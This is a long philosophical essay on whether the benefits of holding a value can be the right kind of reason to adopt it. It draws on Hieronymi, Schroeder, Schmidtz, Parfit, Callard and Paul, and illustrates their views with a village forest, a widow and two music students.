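Hieronymi (2013), in *The Use of Reasons in Thought*, objects to Schroeder's method of treating whatever has the marks of a right-kind reason as one. She argues that an inquiry starts from these marks, and that a good theory can later show that some reasons that have them are of the wrong kind. One of Schroeder's own cases could be an example. He supposes that his wife needs to know now whether he will take the car tomorrow, and that she doesn't mind which. Her need seems to be a right-kind reason to form an intention, though not a reason to drive or not to drive. Hieronymi distinguishes deciding whether to drive from deciding to get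 that decision made. On her account, the wife's need is an excellent reason to get the decision made, but it is the wrong kind of reason for intending to drive or intending not to, because it doesn't bear on whether to drive. The two are different, because people often decide to get a decision made and then find that they can't make it.

This account seems to work for the wife and the car, but the brother's call is harder to explain. Hieronymi says that you have no intention because you find your information insufficient to settle whether to drive. But if you had to decide at once, the same information would be sufficient, and you would stay at home. It seems insufficient only because more is coming. For a version of the case in which the brother will probably be in town, Hieronymi explains that you can't settle on staying because you expect to change your mind. Her explanation doesn't cover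 Schroeder's first version, in which you think that he probably won't be there. You don't expect to change your mind, yet it still makes sense to wait.

Schroeder writes about belief and intention and does not discuss valuing. If his argument also applies to valuing, people can have a right-kind reason to leave a value unsettled while they are still inquiring. Suppose that the botanists have reported on the forest, but the historians will not date the oaks until spring. A citizen could reasonably wait until then before revering or dismissing the forest. The pending evidence does not make the forest any more or less worthy, but it does give the citizen something to gain by keeping an open mind. By contrast, a newspaper that paid its readers to stay undecided would be giving them a wrong-kind reason.

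The inference is weakest where valuing differs from intending. On the theory that Schroeder uses, an intention serves partly to close a question so that we can make plans and rely on them. It is less clear that valuing closes a question, since a person who reveres the forest can go on reading the historians with interest. But reverence does make some answers painful, and someone who has built her life around the forest may look for faults in a report that its oaks date from 1880. On the other hand, she might need to care about the forest a little before she can see what is good about it, in which case an entirely open mind could keep her from some of the evidence.

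Hieronymi would presumably say that the waiting citizen has not yet found enough reason to settle what she thinks of the forest. On both Hieronymi's account and Schroeder's, the citizen makes no mistake by waiting. She therefore has a complaint against the council's school programme even if the forest turns out to merit reverence. A child who begins the songs at seven has a settled attitude to the forest before anyone has dated the oaks, and nobody asked whether there was enough reason yet to settle it.

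### What might replace the line

Hieronymi presents her own theory in *The Wrong Kind of Reason*. She traces the problem to the popular idea that a reason is whatever counts in favour of an action or attitude. Suppose a mob will kill you unless you testify convincingly that the butler is guilty, and you are a terrible liar. The mob's threat then counts in favour of believing that he is guilty, just as evidence of his guilt does. Hieronymi proposes instead that a reason is "a consideration that bears on a question". The evidence bears on whether the butler did it, and to settle that question is to have a belief about it. The threat bears on whether it would be good to believe that he did it, and you can decide that it would be while still thinking him innocent. So the right kind of reason for an attitude bears on the question or questions that a person settles in forming it. Hieronymi calls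 such reasons *constitutive* and the others *extrinsic*.

She thinks that this differs from the object/state distinction because one fact can bear on both questions. Suppose you are hiring someone to run a propaganda campaign. After an hour with one candidate, you notice that she has made you want to believe she is the best person for the job. The fact that you now have a reason to want this belief is evidence that it is true.

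To apply the theory to values, we need to know which questions a person settles in coming to value something. Hieronymi has tried to identify these questions for resentment. Someone who resents an injury takes a position on whether it was a real wrong, on the standing of the person who did it, on her own standing, and on whether the wrong still matters. If she forgives, she changes her mind about whether it still matters. If resentment is ruining her health, that may be a good reason to get treatment, but she can't forgive for that reason, because it doesn't bear on any of these questions. Likewise, someone who comes to revere the forest might settle whether it is worthy, whether it has a claim on our protection, and whether losing it would be a real loss. The number of feuds doesn't bear on any of these.

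Valuing may not fit this model completely. Callard has settled that opera is valuable and still doesn't value it, so settling a question about something's worth does not seem to be enough for valuing it. Hieronymi admits that the commitments in such attitudes will be difficult to identify. She argues that they must be there, because we can ask a person why she admires something, and not only how she came to admire it, and an answer about the benefits of admiring it doesn't answer that question. Persson worries that explaining desirability by reasons for desire will be circular if the question a desire settles is whether its object is desirable.

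Hieronymi doesn't offer the theory as an explanation of value, and she treats whether a reason is of the right kind as separate from whether it is good. In her example, "I am a Capricorn" is a bad reason of the right kind for believing that today will go well. If the belief would cheer me up, that may be a good reason of the wrong kind. In the forest case, the monastery's charter, which described another wood, gave the citizens right-kind reasons for reverence, but their reverence was still incorrect. The council had a good reason of the wrong kind. The theory is less useful for the lonely clerk, because his wish for company was not among the reasons he used, which were all about the forest and therefore of the right kind.

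In earlier work, as Gertken and Kiesewetter summarise it, Schroeder held that the right kind of reasons for an activity are those that everyone engaged in it has because they are engaged in it. Everyone who admires people has reason to admire the generous. Beings who could not feel pain would have no reason to admire the demon, even if they admired others, so the demon's threat gives the wrong kind of reason. In *The Ubiquity of State-Given Reasons* he is no longer sure of the details. He suggests only that each attitude has a distinctive role, and that the benefits and costs connected with that role give reasons of the right kind. Intentions close deliberation so that we can coordinate and plan, so a pending phone call and a wife who needs the car can both give right-kind reasons. Outright belief gives us something to rely on in reasoning, and we benefit from relying on what is true, so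 evidence gives right-kind reasons for belief. Money gives the wrong kind of reason for either attitude because it is not connected with their roles.

If Schroeder is right, we can't tell which benefits are right-kind reasons for valuing until we know what valuing is for. The council might then argue that shared reverence exists to hold communities together, that peace is exactly the benefit connected with this role, and that fewer feuds are therefore a right-kind reason to revere the forest. The same argument would equally support revering a doorknob, so something must be wrong with it. Perhaps the role of reverence is to respond to what is worthy and its social effects are a by-product, but this reply relies on the notion of worth that reasons were supposed to explain. Schroeder notices that the connection with an attitude's role needs care, because a reward for not having an intention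 that plays its ordinary role is connected with that role and still looks like a reason of the wrong kind.

Nathaniel Sharadin uses correctness to explain which reasons are of the right kind. On this approach, part of what makes an attitude admiration is that it is correct only if its object is admirable, and a right-kind reason for admiring someone bears on whether the admiration meets that standard. The demon's threat does not suggest that admiring the demon would be correct. For values, this gives the natural result that age and lichens may be right-kind reasons to revere the forest and peace is not. The approach's weakness is that a philosopher who explains correctness by reasons can't use correctness to explain which reasons are of the right kind. Gertken and Kiesewetter point out that Schroeder is in this position, since he thinks that for an attitude to be correct is for there to be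 sufficient reasons for it.

In *Fittingness First* (2016), Conor McHugh and Jonathan Way avoid the circle by taking it as basic that some attitudes fit their objects. They keep the fitting-attitude analysis of value, but explain reasons by fittingness instead of the reverse. The demon's threat is not a problem for this view, because it doesn't make admiration fitting, whether or not it is a reason to admire. Whether the benefit gives the widow a reason to revere the forest is a separate question from whether the forest merits reverence, and adding up her reasons can't answer the second.

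The drawback of treating fittingness as basic is that nothing more basic explains why danger merits fear and old oaks merit reverence. Cosker Rowland objects that McHugh and Way have not justified treating it as basic, since value is no harder to explain if we begin with reasons than if we begin with fittingness. Cosker Rowland has also defended the sceptics' position. Sceptics can reply that the demon's threat is not a reason to admire the demon, so the analysis has nothing to exclude and we need not treat fittingness as basic to exclude it. The choice between these views therefore depends partly on whether the sceptics are right.

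All these proposals assume that there is one distinction to explain, or at least that a single theory could cover the central cases. Heuer (2018), in *The Relevance of the Wrong Kind of Reasons*, denies this. Suppose I admire a medical researcher because a friend who understands the field tells me that her work is brilliant. I can rationally reason from my friend's testimony to admiring her, so the testimony appears to be a reason of the right kind. But it is not part of what makes her admirable. A philosopher who explains what it is to be admirable in terms of reasons for admiration therefore has to exclude it, along with the demon's threat. Heuer concludes that philosophers have used "wrong kind" in two ways. In the analysis of value, it covers every reason that is not provided by what makes the object valuable. Elsewhere, it covers reasons from which we can't properly reason to the attitude.

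Someone might object that my friend's word is only a reason to believe that there is a reason to admire the researcher. Heuer replies that this would still make it rational for me to admire the researcher. She also doubts that intentions follow the pattern of beliefs. If I care a great deal that you intend to come to my party, and much less whether you come, you can rationally form that intention by coming. But if I cared that you believed something false, you would have no rational way to form that belief for my sake.

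Heuer's point about testimony affects what counts as learning a value. Most citizens can't tell one lichen from another, so if they come to revere the forest, they will do so on a botanist's word. Her word is not one of the features that make the forest worthy, but it is evidence about whether the forest is worthy, so a person who responds to it is responding to more than the benefit of revering the forest. If people had to examine an object themselves to learn to value it, almost nobody would have learned to value old forests, or the music of distant countries before hearing much of it. It seems better to let the botanist's word count if she would have said something else had the trees been a plantation. A teacher in the school programme may use the same words as the botanist, but the council gave him those words without asking what the forest was like.

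## Choosing a value for the good of holding it

Unlike the council, which chose reverence as a value for the pupils, the widow who wants peace with her neighbours is choosing a value for herself. According to one argument, she is bound to fail because nobody truly holds a value that they adopted for its effects.

1. To value a thing for its own sake is, in part, to take some of its features to warrant caring about it.
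2. The benefit of caring about the thing is a fact about the caring, and is not one of those features.
3. So someone who cares about the thing only for the benefit does not take its features to warrant her caring.
4. So she does not value it for its own sake.
5. Anyone who adopts a value for its effects cares about the thing only for the benefit.
6. So nobody who adopts a value for its effects values the thing for its own sake.

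The first premise is Callard's wider version of Scheffler's third condition. It fits even Rafael, who thinks football is worthless but sees Spain's goal as warranting his frustration. The second premise can be doubted when the benefit is something like the joy that only people who love the forest find there. But the widow's benefit is peace with the neighbours, which she would never mention if asked to describe the forest, so we can grant the premise in her case. Steps 3 and 4 then follow.

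The problem is in step 5, which infers a person's present reason for holding a value from her reason for adopting it. The step is true at first. Hieronymi points out in *The Wrong Kind of Reason* that if we could value a thing just by deciding to, as we can turn left, the attitude would not express any conviction that the thing was worth valuing. So the widow does not yet revere the forest on the day she makes her decision. Whether step 5 is still true of her ten years later depends on what happens in between.

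### Kate becomes a surgeon

Bertrand Russell wrote in 1954 that reason "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends". On this view, which is standard in the social sciences, we can reason about how to get what we want but must take our final ends as given. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, argues that we can also use ordinary reasoning about means to choose final ends.

Schmidtz starts with three familiar kinds of ends. If I run two miles just to be out running, the run is a final end. If I run for my health, it is an instrumental end. If I want some exercise and running is what my exercise consists in, it is a constitutive end. He then adds a fourth kind, the maieutic end, "an end achieved through a process of coming to have other ends". The name comes from the method of midwifery attributed to Socrates, who was supposed to help his students give birth to what they already half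 knew.

His example is Kate, a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but wants to settle on a career. She decides to become a surgeon and goes to medical school. Settling on a career was a maieutic end, and she achieved it by adopting the goal of being a surgeon. Years later she pursues surgery for its own sake, although she chose it because she needed something to pursue.

Schmidtz distinguishes choosing an end from pursuing it. By definition we pursue a final end for its own sake, but we may have chosen it for some other reason. So on his view, even if Kate chose surgery as a means to settling on a career, surgery need not be only an instrumental end for her.

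A subtler objection is that choosing something as a final end already means taking it to be good in itself, so our reasons for choosing it and for pursuing it must be the same. Schmidtz thinks that whether they are the same is a question about human psychology, which no definition can settle. He may write because he loves writing, yet have nurtured that love because it would help him get a job at a research university. If the two reasons had to be the same, he could not still want to write after he retired. He allows that coming to love something is seldom a simple act of will and that people grow into a commitment step by step, which makes his claim more modest than it sounds. At eighteen, Kate chooses a course of life that will probably lead her to value surgery later.

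Someone might also suspect that Kate the surgeon is still pursuing a career for the sake of having one. Schmidtz compares two versions of her story. If she had gone into medicine for the prestige and then stopped wanting prestige, she would have lost her reason to be a surgeon. But if she went into medicine because she wanted to settle on a career, that wish does not have to last, because she satisfied it by settling on one. She may still value having a career, just as Schmidtz values his car while it is safely parked, though he would chase it only if the brake failed on a hill.

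The suspicion is harder to dismiss for a more general end that Schmidtz thinks many people have, finding things to live for. A person can always have more to live for, so this end may never go away, and Kate might be pursuing everything else for its sake. Schmidtz answers by supposing that Kate married partly because she wanted someone to love, and that her husband then dies in a car accident. If she were devoted to him only as a means to having someone to live for, her devotion should end and she should look for a replacement. But her devotion continues, and she can't simply go back to where she was before she met him. She came to love him in particular, and no one else would now fill the same place in her life.

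These replies are convincing about Kate, but the widow's end is different. Kate settles on a career just by coming to have a career goal, whereas the widow could come to revere the forest and still not make peace, because her neighbours have to respond. Schmidtz notices cases like hers. A person might be healthier if she ate broccoli for the taste than if she ate it for her health, which would give her an instrumental reason to make eating it a final end. But her rationale would still depend on her wanting to be healthy. Similarly, the widow's rationale for acquiring reverence would lapse if everyone forgave her tomorrow, though any reverence she had by then could remain. Schmidtz's love of writing is a closer parallel than Kate's career, because he wanted a job, and getting one takes more than acquiring a new final end. So the answer to step 5 comes from the difference between choosing an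 end and pursuing it, and it works whether or not the end that prompted the choice was maieutic.

Schmidtz himself limits this answer to showing that final ends can be rational "as choices, not as ends per se". Kate's need for a career is a good reason to choose some career, but it doesn't show whether surgery is worth a life's work. When Schmidtz compares possible ends, he asks how much each would give a person to live for. By this standard, jazz guitar is a poor choice for Kate, because her friends find her playing intolerable and she will never feel competent at it. The standard depends on the person's own sense that what she does is important, and he admits that this sense can mislead. A chess grandmaster's choices may turn him into someone whom those choices completely satisfy, so that he finds chess supremely important partly because he is losing the capacity to care about anything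 else.

### Pascal's advice and two kinds of control

Pascal knew that many readers could accept his wager and still be unable to believe. In the *Pensées*, his notes published after his death, he advises such readers to do as others had done before them and act as if they believed, taking holy water and having masses said. He thought that this behaviour would in time lead to belief. The widow follows the same advice when she learns the songs.

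Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, explains why anyone in this position needs an indirect route. She distinguishes two ways of controlling our own attitudes. The first, *evaluative* control, consists in answering a question. Suppose I think the drive to the airport will take forty-five minutes, and then learn that I have to leave at rush hour. By reconsidering how long the drive will take, I change my belief. The second, *managerial* control, consists in treating my belief as I treat a coffee cup, as an object in the world that I want to be in a certain condition, and doing something to get it into that condition.

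She argues that evaluative control can never respond to the benefits of holding a belief, since these don't bear on whether the belief is true. If I find the benefits convincing, I may intend to acquire the belief, but I then have to carry out that intention by acting on myself, which is management.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett imagined a people, the Credamites, who can acquire a belief just by willing it and then forget that they did so. They seem to show that believing at will is possible. Hieronymi replies that the Credamites only manage their beliefs very efficiently. Speed does not matter, because cooking is fully voluntary even though it takes an hour. A person who could make dinner appear by deciding to would find it easier, but she would have no more control over what she did.

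Management need not be irrational or deceptive. If you can't sleep because you are wondering whether your friends got home through a storm, you might phone them, since you would sleep if you believed they were safe. Your wish for sleep is a reason to call, and their answering the phone is a reason to believe that they are at home. Hieronymi stresses that the benefit of a belief can justify an investigation but not any particular conclusion. Philosophers also imagine pills that would produce the belief directly. In that case, the benefit is your reason for taking the pill and also determines what you end up believing.

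The widow's ceremonies could work in either way. If her wish for peace gets her into the forest, and what she finds there persuades her that it deserves reverence, then managing her own attitudes has led her to investigate. Or the singing might simply produce the feeling of reverence. Pascal would probably have said that his method was not like a pill, because he thought that the reader's passions were preventing belief and that religious habits would weaken them. But holy water is not evidence, so at best it removes an obstacle. Practice has a better claim to count as investigation when the aim is to value something rather than believe it, if some of a thing's worth is visible only to people who already care about it a little. This is also why we often can't tell during the practice which way it is working.

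Pascal's convert and the widow also differ in what happens if they remember how they changed. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) supposes that he is fatally ill and pays a hypnotist to make him believe he is healthy. The hypnotist would also have to make him forget the visit, since he could not keep the belief if he remembered where it came from. Schmidtz, by contrast, can remember that he cultivated his love of writing for the sake of a job and still love it. If Parfit remembered the visit, he would know that he had no evidence for his belief and strong evidence against it. Schmidtz's motive is no evidence against writing, and he has since spent years finding out what writing is like. A widow who had got her reverence from a pill, and had never been to the forest, might find the memory much more troubling.

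### The drug and the robber

Even if the benefits of a value are a good reason to acquire it, they may not justify what someone does out of that value once she has it. Parfit argues for a similar point with an example he calls Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

A man breaks into my house and hears me calling the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away. He says I have five minutes to open the safe where I keep my gold, or he will shoot my children one by one. If I give him the gold, he will probably kill us all, because we could identify his car. If I refuse, he will probably kill one child to show that he means it. I have a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and I drink some. I tell the man that I love my children and ask him to kill them. He tortures me, and I beg him to go on. Since no threat can now move me, he has nothing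 to gain by staying, and he leaves.

Taking the drug was rational on any plausible theory. But while it lasts I act very irrationally, and my good reason for taking it does not make those acts less irrational. Parfit calls this rational irrationality. He concludes that it can be irrational to act on a motive even if it was rational to acquire the motive and would be irrational to lose it.

David Gauthier, who argued that acting morally is rational even at some cost to oneself, disagreed. He held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is in our interests to have. In the robbery, he said, my crazy behaviour benefits me because it persuades the man to leave. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replies with a version in which the robber sees me take the drug and already knows what it does, so nothing I do afterwards has any good effects.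 I then beat my children because I love them, and burn my manuscripts because I want to preserve them. Gauthier's view implies that these acts are still rational because they come from a disposition that has saved my life, which Parfit finds hard to believe.

Parfit uses another example to separate the grounds for acquiring a disposition from the grounds for keeping it. You and I live on a desert island, and neither of us can hide our dispositions from the other. You have a bomb, and you make me your slave by threatening to blow us both up. I escape by becoming someone who ignores threats, since you will see that threatening me is now pointless. One day, just after a rescue party has landed on the beach, you forget that I ignore threats and say you will set off the bomb unless I give you a coconut. I had excellent grounds for acquiring the disposition, and it may already have saved my life.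 But I now have every reason to get rid of it if I can, and to hand over the coconut.

Gauthier could retreat to the claim that it is rational to act on a disposition only for as long as having it benefits us. Parfit points out that this would undermine Gauthier's defence of promises. Being trustworthy may benefit me while you are deciding whether to make an agreement with me, but when I have to do my part, I might gain more by quickly and secretly becoming untrustworthy.

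Values are in some ways like these dispositions. Suppose the oaks turn out to be a plantation with no special worth, and the widow's reverence leads her to refuse to let anyone cut a firebreak. Her reverence has given her ten years of peace with her neighbours, which was a good reason to acquire it, but that doesn't make it sensible to leave the village exposed to fire. The reason for acquiring a value can also disappear, as on the island. If a new quarrel divides the village into friends and enemies of the forest, her reverence, which once ended feuds, will cause them. She will then have the same kind of reason to lose it as she had to acquire it, and still no reason to think less of the oaks.

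The drug case differs from the widow's because nothing justifies the madman's acts, while the forest may justify hers if it merits reverence. The benefit would then be a reason for her to acquire the value, and the oaks would give her reasons to act on it. A new value might also give a person new reasons. Parfit describes a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. She often works until she is exhausted and depressed, but without this desire she would find her work boring, and her life would be worse on the whole. If only happiness is good for her, she acts irrationally whenever she overworks, as a result of having the desire that makes her happiest. If fulfilling her strongest desires is what is good for her, the overwork may be good for her because it makes the books better.

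This second possibility is plausible when the thing is worth caring about, but much less so when it is worthless. The man who chose the forest near his daughter's house out of ten equally good ones has more reason afterwards to look after that forest than the other nine. But if someone managed to love the demon's saucer of mud, loving it would not give her a good reason to risk her life to keep the rain off it. So caring seems able to add to the reasons a thing's worth provides, but not to replace them.

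Parfit also has an argument about the beliefs that go with a new value. He considers a theory on which each person should do whatever is best for himself. This theory might advise people to believe that it is rational to keep promises even when doing so is worse for them. If the theory is true, that belief is false, and if the theory is false, its advice doesn't support the belief. In the later paper he credits this objection to Shelly Kagan. It applies equally to a hedonist who makes herself believe, in order to be happier, that her friends matter for their own sakes. If hedonism is true, her new belief is false. If hedonism is false, her friends may well matter for their own sakes, but she did not find this out by following hedonism.

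### Moral reasons to adopt a value

So far the benefits have mostly gone to the person who acquires the value, which might seem to be why they are the wrong kind of reason to adopt it. They can also go to others. A woman who joins a lifeboat crew learns that loyal crews save more lives, so she tries to become loyal to hers.

Her reason is a moral one. Loyal crews save more lives, which is an object-given reason to value loyalty, at least as a means to saving people. But loyalty to her crew is an attitude towards these particular people, and the number of lives it saves does not show that they, or their coxswain, deserve it. So a reason can be unselfish, and even morally compelling, and still be of the wrong kind. In Callard's terms, this is self-cultivation, because the woman is changing herself to serve a value she already has, saving lives. The change may make her a better person, but it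 doesn't mean she has learned anything about the crew.

Parfit examines moral reasons of this sort in discussing consequentialism, the theory that we ought always to do whatever would make the outcome best. Consequentialists have a reason not to become people who care only about outcomes. Much of our happiness comes from loving particular people and from wanting to do our work well, and a population of pure do-gooders would lose most of it. People also easily deceive themselves about the effects of what they want to do. Someone who wants another person dead will easily come to believe that the death would be for the best, so a strong aversion to killing produces better outcomes than a readiness to kill whenever it seems useful.

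Clare, a consequentialist in one of Parfit's examples, loves her child, and her love is among the best motives she could have. She can give her child some benefit or give a stranger a much greater one, and she chooses her child. She accepts that her theory makes this act wrong, but she thinks she should not feel remorse, because the act comes from a love that it would have been wrong to make herself lose. Parfit calls this blameless wrongdoing. It would be better still if a parent's love stopped whenever several strangers' lives were at stake, but human love can't be adjusted so finely, and nobody can lose it in the few minutes an emergency allows.

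Some critics say that Clare can't believe she is acting wrongly if she thinks she should feel no remorse. Parfit answers that her theory directly implies that the act is wrong, and that the goodness of her motive bears only on whether she deserves blame. As in the robbery, the good that comes of having a motive is a reason to have it, but we have to judge the acts that follow separately. Here the reasons are moral rather than self-interested.

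The lifeboat woman could be in a worse position than Clare. Suppose the coxswain has been selling the crew's fuel and asks her to lie for him. The fact that loyal crews save more lives does not make it right to lie, although it may excuse her if she does. Clare can see her child exactly as he is and still love him, but the woman may be able to stay loyal to the coxswain only if she avoids thinking about the fuel. Her moral reason for becoming loyal then gives her a motive not to find out whether he deserves her loyalty.

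### Two histories

A person can adopt a value on one basis and later hold it on another, and the change can go in either direction.

The widow goes to the ceremonies for a year because she wants peace, and mostly thinks about her neighbours while she sings. Then the man next to her shows her a lichen that grows on almost no other oaks. She learns to recognise it and starts looking for it on her own. By the fifth year her quarrels are over and the ceremonies have become rather dull, but she goes to the forest most weeks in winter, when nobody else is there. She is upset when the historians report that the oaks date from 1880. She gives up the part of her reverence that rested on the trees' great age, but after some thought keeps the part that rested on the lichens, which the botanists have checked again.

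The botanist who wrote about the lichens has the opposite history. She came to revere the forest by studying it for twenty years, and she would have said so if it had disappointed her. The society then made her the forest's keeper, with a house, a salary and a seat of honour at the ceremonies. She rarely looks at the trees now. When a student brings her evidence that the oldest lichens are dying, she dismisses it for faults she would have overlooked in a report she liked. If the society offered her the same post in another forest, she would soon be just as devoted to that one.

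The claim that the botanist now holds her value only for gain could mean two things. She may have stopped caring and be keeping up appearances, in which case steps 1 to 4 of the argument apply and she does not value the forest at all. Or she may still feel awe and sincerely think that the lichens warrant it, though the feeling would fade without the house and the honour. In that case she still takes the forest's features to warrant her caring, so the argument does not show that her valuing is a sham. The problem is that bad news about the forest no longer affects how she feels about it. The argument concerns what a person takes to warrant her attitude, so it can't be used to identify a motive she hasn't noticed.

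The widow's reverence began with a benefit but is now based on the lichens, so a value's origin does not settle whether someone truly holds it. The botanist's case shows that the origin also does not settle whether someone is now responding to the thing's worth. A value's origin does not show whether the forest merits reverence, or whether either woman should keep her value.

How somebody came to hold a value does affect whether their holding it is evidence that it is correct. The botanist's early reverence came from careful study, so it is still some evidence that the forest is worth revering, though her present devotion adds nothing further. Hieronymi notes that people can keep an attitude long after forgetting their reasons for it, so the botanist's early work could still support her reverence even if she forgot the details. The new evidence about the lichens weakens that support, and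 her salary only explains why she ignores that evidence. The widow's first feelings of reverence, like the pupils', were not evidence about the forest. Her later judgement may be, since she has looked closely at the lichens and changed her mind about the oaks.

We should trust that judgement a little less than if she had never had a quarrel to mend. Years of singing, like the grandmaster's devotion to chess, may have changed what she finds important, and with it the standards by which she judges the lichens. She can't correct for this just by noticing that her reasons are now all about the forest, because the lonely clerk's were too. It is better evidence that she gave up part of her reverence after the historians reported, since a wish for peace would hardly have led her to do so.

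## Learning to see the worth of something new

The widow joined the ceremonies to make peace with her neighbours, and learned about the lichens only by chance. Other people set out to learn what is good about something. Suppose a young joiner, who has worked with oak for years without thinking much about oak trees, goes on one of the botanist's winter walks, finds it odd and interesting, and signs up for a year of them. He can't say what he expects to gain, except that the botanist seems to see something in the forest that he doesn't. If he ends up revering the forest, most people would say he has learned something. But it is hard to explain how he could have had a good reason to try to acquire a value he didn't yet share.

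### Old values and new ones

Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, a chapter of her book *Aspiration*, turns an argument of Galen Strawson's about moral responsibility into a dilemma about values:

1. A new value either follows rationally from the values a person already has, or it doesn't.
2. If it follows, she is only working out what she was already committed to, and the value isn't really new.
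3. If it doesn't follow, nothing she valued gave her a reason to acquire it, so the change happened to her and was not her own doing.
4. So nobody can rationally give herself a new value.

Callard argues that a person can't escape the dilemma by stepping back and approving of a value. Suppose I value music, honesty and thrift. If I ask whether music is worth valuing, my love of music will influence the answer. I could ask instead whether someone who valued only honesty and thrift should value music too, but I am not that person, so the answer doesn't tell me what to do. I could also ask which values would fit best with the rest of mine. A feminist might conclude in this way that she ought to value a kind of political activism she doesn't care about. She has then changed her mind about what she ought to value, but she still doesn't care about the activism.

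L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) makes the difficulty more precise. Some experiences teach us what they are like, which we could not have learned without having them. Her example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science is the durian, a fruit that people tend either to love or to despise. Hearing that it smells of dead rats won't tell you what it tastes like or how you will feel about it. Some experiences change a person's central preferences and aims. Paul calls an experience transformative if it does both, and her main example is becoming a parent.

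The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains why such experiences are a problem for the usual theory of rational choice. To decide whether to bet, you multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the results. A bet that wins $105 half the time and loses $100 the other half is worth $2.50 on average, so you have some reason to take it. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't do this calculation if she doesn't know what being a parent is like, because she can't assign a value to it. Her preferences may also change when the child arrives, and it is unclear whether she should go by her present preferences or her later ones. This brings back Callard's dilemma. The joiner can go by his present preferences, and only serve what he already cares about, or go by those of the man he might become, and rely on values he doesn't hold.

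Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates our ignorance. Elizabeth Harman argues that looking after a much younger sibling gives some evidence of what being a parent is like. Amy Kind thinks a person with a good imagination could start from babysitting and gradually work up to imagining parenthood. Paul replies that anyone who knew enough in this way would already have had the transformative experience. Others accept that we are ignorant but deny that it matters. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe what it is like. It seems rational to look. Richard Pettigrew proposes finding out how people's preferences tend to change after an experience and giving those later preferences some weight in the decision.

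These last two replies may show that it can be rational to undergo a change of values, but they don't show that anyone who does so learns anything. If nineteen out of twenty graduates of the school programme were glad that they revered the forest, that would be a reason to enrol, but if a pill had the same record, that would be just as good a reason to take it.

### Eating meat and reading Greek

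Callard's answer starts from two changes in her own life. She was a vegetarian when she visited relatives in Hungary, and she kept refusing the food they had cooked. She already valued hospitality and thought that a good guest enjoys what she is offered, so she set out to like meat as well as to eat it. This is self-cultivation, as with the lifeboat woman's loyalty, and Callard could tell in advance what she would gain.

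Callard had also, in her early twenties, started a doctorate in Classics. If someone had asked her why, she would have said something vague about a fulfilling life. She could see something good in the life of a classicist, but none of her existing values required her to lead it, and the fulfilment she imagined was very different from any she had known. She was working to like it, not trying it out as one tries a new flavour of ice cream. She translated thousands of pages, wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus, and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. In time she became grateful to the scribes who had copied the manuscripts, and then felt responsible for keeping the texts available to others. This is aspiration, which means working to acquire a value that one doesn't yet have and only partly grasps.

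The two cases differ in what justifies the change. Callard acquired a taste for meat for the sake of hospitality, but she wanted to love Classics for its own sake. The dilemma assumes that a person's earlier values must determine what her later values ought to be. Callard thinks aspiration reverses this order. The aspirant judges her present efforts by the values of the person she is trying to become, whom she looks up to and tries to understand.

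Callard replies that the aspirant's present desires and ideas bring about the change, though it may sound as if the future were causing the past. The later self matters only when we ask whether those desires and ideas are succeeding.

### Two music students

Callard explains the aspirant's reasons by comparing two students in a music appreciation class, whom Katsafanas (2019) calls Brad and Jane in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*. Brad wants a good grade and would be happy to get one without understanding music. Jane wants one too, but she would refuse any method of getting it that didn't also help her appreciate music. She doesn't appreciate music properly yet. She makes herself sit through symphonies, promises herself chocolate if she listens a bit longer, and can't say to her own satisfaction what she hopes to get out of the class.

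The grade gives Brad a good reason to do his homework, but it would be the wrong kind of reason for valuing music. Even if the teacher could detect sincere love of music and gave marks for it, the marks would have no more bearing on music's worth than the demon's threat has on the worth of mud.

Jane's chocolate doesn't bear on the worth of music either. But she uses it as a reason to stay in her seat during the slow movement, and whether she comes to care about the music depends on what she hears in it. In Hieronymi's terms, the chocolate justifies the investigation and leaves the conclusion open. If the piece is dull, more chocolate will get her to hear more of it without giving her anything to appreciate. Someone who already loved music wouldn't need the chocolate, so Jane's need for it shows only that she doesn't love music yet.

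If Jane said that she was listening to music because it is valuable, she would be claiming to love it more than she does. If she said that she was listening for the grade, she would be putting herself in the same category as Brad. Callard thinks that we can't add the two reasons together, because that would describe someone who already loves music, and it would be strange for such a person to take a beginners' course. She concludes that Jane has a single reason with two faces, which she calls a proleptic reason. The near face consists of things that appeal to Jane now, such as the grade, and the far face is the value of music, which Jane will fully see only later.

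### Is ordinary interest enough?

Katsafanas agrees that people aim at acquiring new values but doubts that this requires a new kind of reason. He used to hate running, though he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and having a challenge. As he kept at it, running became easier, and he noticed things in it that he had missed, such as the satisfaction of persisting despite pain. Eventually he loved running for its own sake. He had sufficient reason to run at every stage, and we can explain how his reasons changed without mentioning the runner he would become.

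He adds that reasons often combine in ways other than simple addition. A good athlete wants to win and also wants opponents who might beat him, so he looks for people who are difficult but not impossible to beat, and nobody thinks this requires a reason with two faces. It is also common to have only a rough idea of what one is doing. A man arguing with a friend about who is to blame for something knows that he is arguing, but he may not know that an old resentment keeps him at it. Jane can at least say that music seems valuable to her and that people she respects love it, which is enough to make sense of her taking the class.

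Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, argues that all the aspirant needs is ordinary interest and desire. He complains that Callard's music student never seems to want to listen to any music. He describes a different student, who hears a piece that baffles and intrigues her, reads a critic who heard more in it than she did, and takes the class to find out what she missed. Her understanding is partial, but she already has it, and when her enthusiasm flags she can remind herself of what first interested her. Wolfson thinks that a student with no such interest, who drags herself through symphonies because she believes she ought to like them, is concerned with her own shortcomings, so her reason for taking the class is about herself rather than music.

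This second description is useful whether or not it fits Jane. Wishing to be a person who appreciates music is a state-given reason for appreciating it, so Wolfson's reluctant student has something in common with Brad. Both may be hard to distinguish from people who are really learning. Thomason (2019), in *Review of "Aspiration"*, points out that someone trying to like yoga may not know whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself so. Her friends may not know either, particularly if she thinks she is expected to like it. Thomason allows that she may find out in time, but this is much harder while she is still trying.

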